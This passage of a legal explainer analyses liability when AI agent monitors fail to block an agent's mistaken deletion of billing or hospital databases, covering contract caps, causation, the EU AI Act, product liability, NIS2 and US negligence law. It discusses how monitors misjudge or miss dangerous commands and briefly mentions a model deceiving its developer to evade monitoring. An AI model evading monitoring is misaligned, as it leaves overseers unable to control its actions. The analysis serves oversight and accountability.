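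States define gross negligence differently. In Nevada, it means failing to use "even the slightest degree of care", according to the US District Court for the District of Nevada. A provider that tested its monitor, even badly, could argue that it took some care. English law has no general rule that gross negligence defeats a liability cap, so a customer of Apollo would have to argue that the cap was unreasonable.

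### Causation when an alert is late

A provider that raises an alert late is responsible only for the losses that a prompt alert would have prevented. Suppose an agent deletes the billing database at 2:05, and the provider reviews sessions only after they end. The contract requires the provider to call within half an hour, but it calls at 5:35, three hours late. If the database takes the same time to rebuild no matter when work starts, and each hour without it costs $10,000, the delay caused $30,000 of the loss. The provider could not have prevented the rest, because a deletion can take a few seconds.

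Attacks by intruders often leave more time for a warning. The attacker was in Blackbaud's systems for about three months, and Heartland's intruder took about five months to reach the payment network. A warning in either period might have prevented most of the harm. Some agent failures are also slow. If an agent copied a few client records in each of 50 sessions, a monitoring provider that should have noticed after five would share responsibility for the records copied in the other 45.

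The customer must also show that it would have acted on the warning. Law360's *ACE American Insurance Company v. Accellion, Inc* (2021) describes another claim by Ace, made after a Boston law firm paid hackers $2 million. Ace alleged that Accellion, which ran a file-transfer service, hadn't properly notified the firm of a critical security update. To win such a case, an insurer would need evidence that the firm would have installed the update in time, such as records of how quickly it had installed earlier ones.

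For a coding agent, the warning may go to the developer. If the monitor had asked for approval instead of blocking the deletion, the developer might have approved it without thinking. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved an obviously dangerous command, so a provider could argue that its warning would probably have made no difference. The customer could reply that its developers saw few warnings and read them carefully. The customer's approval records would be the best evidence for either side.

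### Three versions of the billing session

Assume that the billing company uses a commercial monitor with a $12,000 cap, and that the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence.

Suppose first that the monitor never flags the deletion because the model mistakes the live database for a test copy. The company can prove its loss and can probably prove that a correct decision would have prevented it. But it has little evidence of breach, since even a careful provider's monitor can miss an incident. It would need more evidence from the provider's records, such as an untested update or complaints from other customers about the same command. The provider would ask whether the company had listed the database as live. If it hadn't, the company would have failed to give the monitor information that only the customer had. Its position would then resemble Heartland's, and it would probably recover nothing.

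Now suppose the monitor identifies the database as live but scores the deletion 4 out of 10 and lets it run. The billing company's case is better here because the provider's own scoring guide might say that such a deletion should score 9. The explanation stored with the score would show that the monitor had identified the database as live. A written instruction from the billing company would help further. In July 2025, Clorox sued its IT supplier Cognizant for $380 million over a 2023 attack, alleging that Cognizant's help desk gave hackers passwords without checking who they were, contrary to Clorox's procedures. Cognizant responded that Clorox had hired it only for limited help desk work, not to manage its security. A broken procedure is easier to prove than poor judgment, so a written rule against deleting live databases would help both the monitor and the billing company's case in court.

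Even so, one low score looks like ordinary carelessness. A model has no state of mind that a court could call reckless, so a claimant would have to look at what the provider's staff knew and decided. If the staff had tested the model properly and had no reason to expect this error, the company could recover no more than $12,000, and the exclusion for lost data might reduce that to nothing.

In the last version, the monitor scores the deletion 9, but a fault prevents it from blocking the command or sending the alert. The provider's engineers have known about the fault for three weeks and haven't told customers. This resembles the allegations in *Abacus*, and the company could reasonably argue gross negligence. If it succeeded, it could claim the full $500,000. Internal messages showing when the engineers learned of the fault would matter more than anything in the transcript.

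The provider could still defend itself, for example by showing that its engineers were working on a repair and had judged the fault to be minor. If the company's administrator noticed that alerts had stopped and did nothing, courts in many states could reduce the award. The *Affinity* order suggests that a customer under Delaware law should present gross negligence as a reason to lift the contract's cap rather than as a separate claim. If the contract contained a waiver of subrogation like ADT's, the company's insurer might be unable to recover anything.

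### How monitoring an agent differs

In the intruder and burglary cases, a criminal caused the harm, and the customer and the monitor were both trying to keep that person out. An AI agent is the customer's own tool and works with access the customer gave it. A monitoring provider can fairly say that the customer created the danger, which a shop owner with a burglar alarm usually hasn't done. With no criminal to share the blame, the dispute is more likely to focus on the customer's decisions and on the company that developed the agent's model.

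But a blocking monitor has more control than an alarm company. An alarm company can call the police, who may arrive too late, whereas a blocking monitor can stop the command from running. That makes causation easier to prove, because blocking the command would have saved the database. It also makes the customer's reliance more reasonable, since the customer may have stopped checking commands itself because the provider offered to check them.

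A monitor that can block dangerous commands creates another kind of liability, because it can also stop useful work. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike for losses it put at more than $500 million. In May 2025, a Georgia judge let Delta continue with claims that included gross negligence and computer trespass, although CrowdStrike had invoked the economic loss rule. The judge did not decide whether Delta was right that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer.

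The risk of being sued over missed incidents could affect whether providers let agents continue unchecked when a monitor fails. An agent that continues could delete something without being caught, but stopping all agents could halt every customer's work at once. The contract should state which the provider will do, so that the customer can plan for it and a court can tell whether the monitor worked as the provider promised.

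## Statutes on who answers for harm done by an agent

A liability cap binds the companies that signed the contract, but not a regulator or a person the agent has injured. Their rights come from statutes and the general law of negligence, and depend heavily on the kind of harm. Suppose the company in the billing session also runs a hospital's prescribing system, and the agent deletes that system's live database instead. With the allergy records gone, the hospital gives penicillin to an allergic patient. The agent ran the same command and the monitor made the same mistake, but the patient may have claims that a business with lost billing records does not.

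### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for an AI system between the company that develops it, or sells it under its own name, and the organisation that uses it. The Act calls the developer the "provider", which is easy to confuse with a monitoring provider.

The EU AI Act's monitoring duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI systems that sort emergency patients by urgency and many AI medical devices, but not normally the billing agent. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a customer that uses a high-risk system to monitor how it operates and suspend it if it presents a risk. After a serious incident, the customer must immediately tell the developer, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 72* separately requires the developer to collect and analyse data on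 the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from customers or other sources, which could include a monitoring provider.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the developer to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for the disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. For medical devices, only breaches of fundamental rights need a report under the AI Act, because the EU's medical device rules already require reports of injuries.

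The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets these duties broadly. An AI system can cause harm indirectly, for example by rating a patient as low risk so that a doctor misses an illness. A longer hospital stay can count as serious harm, and the permanent loss of patient data can count as an irreversible disruption. Under the draft, customers should tell the developer about a serious incident within 24 hours. The Act set a deadline of August 2025 for this guidance, but no final version seems to have appeared.

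As Sidhu and colleagues point out, the Act's definition covers only harm that has happened, so a customer need not report a near miss, such as a deletion that its monitor blocked. If harm does occur, the developer must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The draft guidance lists disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files as examples of such changes. A hospital that wants to reconfigure its monitor right after an incident should therefore save the old settings and logs first.

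### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Article 26 and log-keeping duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73. Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that they fall under the general start date of 2 August 2026. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on the same date, according to Data Protection Report (2026). But the rules that define a high-risk system were also postponed, so in practice the reporting duties do not yet apply to any system.

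Systems on the market before the new dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A public hospital could therefore use an older system for years before these duties apply.

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. If a coding agent built on such a model injured a patient, the model's developer might have to report it, even though coding agents are not normally high-risk systems.

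### Hiring a monitor doesn't transfer the duties

Article 26 leaves customers free to organise their own resources for human oversight, so a hospital may use an outside firm's analysts. The hospital must still ensure that the oversight happens, and it can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't. It can't rely on monitoring software alone, because the Act requires oversight by people with suitable training and authority.

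The hospital's contract should require the provider to report incidents within a few hours, because the reporting period starts when the developer or customer becomes aware of the incident, and a regulator might treat the hospital as knowing whatever the provider knew. The hospital also needs a way for its own staff to report problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

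The Act can impose duties on a monitoring provider. If a developer builds the provider's monitor into a high-risk system, Article 25 requires them to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs to comply. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking this rule.

A monitor could itself be a high-risk system. That category includes safety components used to run electricity and water supplies, and the amended definition of "safety component" covers components intended to prevent risks to the health and safety of people or property. The Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A monitor that only blocks hackers fits this exclusion, but one that stops an agent from mistakenly shutting down a water pump may not.

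### Defective products in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Member states must write its rules into national law. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

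IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, lists standalone software, software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. Software developers count as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) explains, and so do companies that put their own name on somebody else's product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a business selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for financial loss.

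The billing company can't use the directive because only human beings can claim under it. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A self-employed developer therefore couldn't claim for a lost client database. According to the preamble, the directive excludes professional data to avoid too many lawsuits. Another reason is that businesses can keep backups, buy insurance and negotiate with suppliers, whereas a patient has no say in how a hospital monitors its agents. This reason is weaker for a small firm that has to accept a supplier's standard terms.

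### Whether a monitor is a product, a component or a related service

The patient could most simply argue that the monitor is itself a product. Self-hosted Watcher is software that Apollo supplies to customers, and the hosted version is software as a service, so both probably qualify. A human analyst's work is a service, so the directive would not cover an analyst who misread an alert.

A monitor can also be a component, which is any item or related service integrated into a product or connected with it. The component's maker is liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer had included or authorised it. A monitor that a medical software company builds into its agent would be such a component. If the hospital itself connects Watcher to Claude Code, Anthropic has provided the hooks but hasn't necessarily authorised the connection, because under the directive's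 preamble, making a connection technically possible doesn't amount to consent.

EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* lists the provider of a related service among the businesses that the draft directive covered. A related service is a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. A coding agent can work without a monitor, so most monitors wouldn't qualify. The patient's lawyer could reply that the agent's commands fail when Watcher stops responding, but the agent depends on Watcher only because the hospital chose to install it. The argument would be much stronger if the agent's maker had sold it with a monitor and designed it not to run without one.

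### Whether a missed incident is a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, Article 7 requires courts to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A smoke alarm that does not sound during a fire is an obvious example, and a monitor that approves the deletion of a hospital's live database seems similar.

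Apollo could answer that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect monitor, and that it advertises a 93% catch rate. The patient could reply that people in a hospital never saw that figure, and that Watcher flagged every test case that was as serious as this one. Article 7 lists the failure as one of several circumstances, so a miss doesn't automatically prove a defect. No court seems to have applied the new rule to a monitor.

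Other parts of the directive favour the patient. Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A court can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can't limit this liability by contract, and the hospital's mistakes don't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.

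The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. The directive would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove, including claims by businesses. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal had left (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). Later that month, Stanciuc reported that lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back (*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

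The new directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes manufacturers liable without fault. But it is unsettled whether software delivered online counts as a product under that Act.

### Cybersecurity duties on security providers

Cybersecurity law regulates some monitoring companies directly, regardless of their contracts. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires managed security service providers to secure their own systems and report significant incidents. It generally covers medium-sized and large companies, including any with at least 50 employees. A British provider that serves EU customers must appoint a representative in the EU.

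NIS2 defines these providers as companies that manage customers' IT and help them manage cybersecurity risks. Those risks include ones that don't involve a hacker, because NIS2 defines an incident as any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A company that hosts a monitor that can block commands on customers' machines therefore probably qualifies, while one that only licenses software for customers to run themselves is less likely to.

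After a significant incident, the provider must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. EU rules adopted in 2024 treat a complete outage of a managed security service for more than 30 minutes as significant, even if nobody is hurt. The provider might not have to report a deletion it missed, even one that injured a patient, because its own service kept running and the lost data was on the customer's system. The hospital, which NIS2 usually covers too, would have to report the loss.

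Under NIS2, regulators can fine the largest providers up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The patient receives none of this money, but a breach could help show that a provider was careless.

Another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers self-hosted software. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting them. This duty would cover a vulnerability that let attackers switch off the monitor's blocking, but not an ordinary error by the scoring model.

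In November 2025, the UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend its 2018 cyber security rules to medium-sized and large managed service providers. As introduced, the bill covers companies that access their customers' systems, by connecting to them or otherwise. A self-hosted monitor that its maker can't access would probably fall outside the bill.

### Negligence claims by people outside the contract

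American law has a rule for companies whose careless protective work leads to a stranger's injury. It appears in section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of case law that many state courts follow. The rule applies to anyone who undertakes a service for another person that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third party or that party's property. If they perform it carelessly and physical harm results, the third party can claim in any of these situations:

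- the carelessness increased the risk of harm
- the company had taken over a duty that its customer owed to the third party
- the customer or the third party relied on the service

In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld awards against an insurer that had inspected the safety of a building site where a hoist fell, killing and injuring workers. The insurer had no contract with the workers and had not built the hoist, so the case is a useful precedent for an injured patient.

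A monitoring provider would prefer to rely on *Paz v. State of California* (2000). A motorcyclist was hurt at a junction where companies were late in installing a traffic signal. The California Supreme Court rejected the claim against those companies, partly because the delay had not made the junction more dangerous. A provider could likewise argue that the agent would have deleted the database even without a monitor.

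The patient's best answer would be that the hospital relied on the monitor. If the hospital stopped requiring staff to approve commands after installing the monitor, the patient could argue that the monitor had replaced a check that might have prevented the injury. The hospital's old and new approval settings would be important evidence. The provider could reply that people approve most dangerous commands anyway, as Anthropic's study of paid testers found.

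Liability also depends on what the provider knew about its customer. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women who said that breast implants had harmed them sued Dow Chemical, which had researched the safety of silicone for the implants' maker. The California Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical could not have recognised the research as necessary to protect these women. A provider could make a similar argument if it sold a general monitoring tool to a software company without learning that the company's agents work on hospital systems, but not if it had the hospital's prescribing database on its list of live systems.

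English courts have drawn a similar line between injury and other losses. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to an injured passenger. But in *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords held that a surveyor's organisation owed no duty to the owners of cargo lost when a damaged ship sank after the surveyor had allowed it to sail.

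### California's rule on autonomous AI

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The hospital could not escape liability by showing that nobody had told the agent to delete the database. A monitoring provider also could not use this defense for its scoring model, because it develops or uses that model.

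The law leaves other defences in place. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was partly to blame. The law also doesn't create a new right to sue, so a claimant still has to prove negligence or another established claim.

California's SB 53 covers reporting rather than compensation. Sidhu and colleagues explain that developers of the most advanced models must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts as such an incident, but only if it happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. If an agent deleted one hospital's records by mistake, that would probably not meet the definition.

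### Legal protection for companies that use outside verifiers

Some proposals would reward companies for having their AI systems checked. The original version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence in court against some injury and property claims if a private organisation approved by the state had certified their system. The bill did not become law that year, and no state had enacted such a defence by the start of 2026.

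Texas has a narrower protection, which took effect in January 2026. Its AI law bans a few intentional uses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company can defend itself by showing that it discovered the violation through testing or feedback from others. An alert from an outside monitor might qualify, but the defence wouldn't stop a patient from suing for negligence. A related Ohio law from 2018 gives companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches.

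Supporters argue that legal protection would give companies a reason to pay for checks they might otherwise skip. If a developer faces a 1% chance each year of a $50 million injury claim, full protection would be worth about $500,000 a year to it. But much of that value would come from compensation that injured patients would no longer receive. The developer would also have a reason to choose the most lenient verifier, since any approved certificate would bring the same protection.

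A weaker version would let a court presume that a certified company took reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A hospital patient, for example, could use the monitor's records to show that someone had switched off blocking or ignored an alert. A law that protects companies for using a monitor should also state whether they keep that protection when the monitor is off, because a certificate is poor evidence of whether the monitor was running months later.

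### The two deletions compared

| Law | The billing company loses its data | A hospital patient is injured |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No incident report from the company | A report from the model developer may be due now, and from others only if the system is high-risk |
| Product Liability Directive | No claim | Possible claims against the makers of the agent and the monitor |
| NIS2 | A report only if the company is in a covered sector | A report from the hospital |
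| Section 324A | Probably no claim, unless a court treats lost data as physical harm | A possible claim against the monitoring provider |
| The provider's liability cap | Limits the company's claim | Doesn't limit the patient's claim |

The billing company can rely only on its contract and insurance, and Clifford Chance notes that suppliers' standard terms usually leave customers responsible for third-party claims over an agent's actions.

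The patient would probably sue the hospital first. The hospital owes its patients a duty of care, and it would have to explain why it had no backup of the allergy records and why nobody asked about allergies before giving the drug. Those failures could reduce the provider's share of the blame in many American states, though not to zero if the provider was careless.

Suppose a court in the United States puts the patient's loss at $2 million and assigns 30% of the blame to the provider. If the patient sued the provider directly, the provider could owe at least $600,000. If the patient instead recovered everything from the hospital, and the hospital then made a claim under White Circle's standard terms, the $12,000 cap might apply. Apollo's terms don't cap liability for injuries caused by its own negligence, so a hospital that used Watcher could have a better chance of recovering the provider's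 share.
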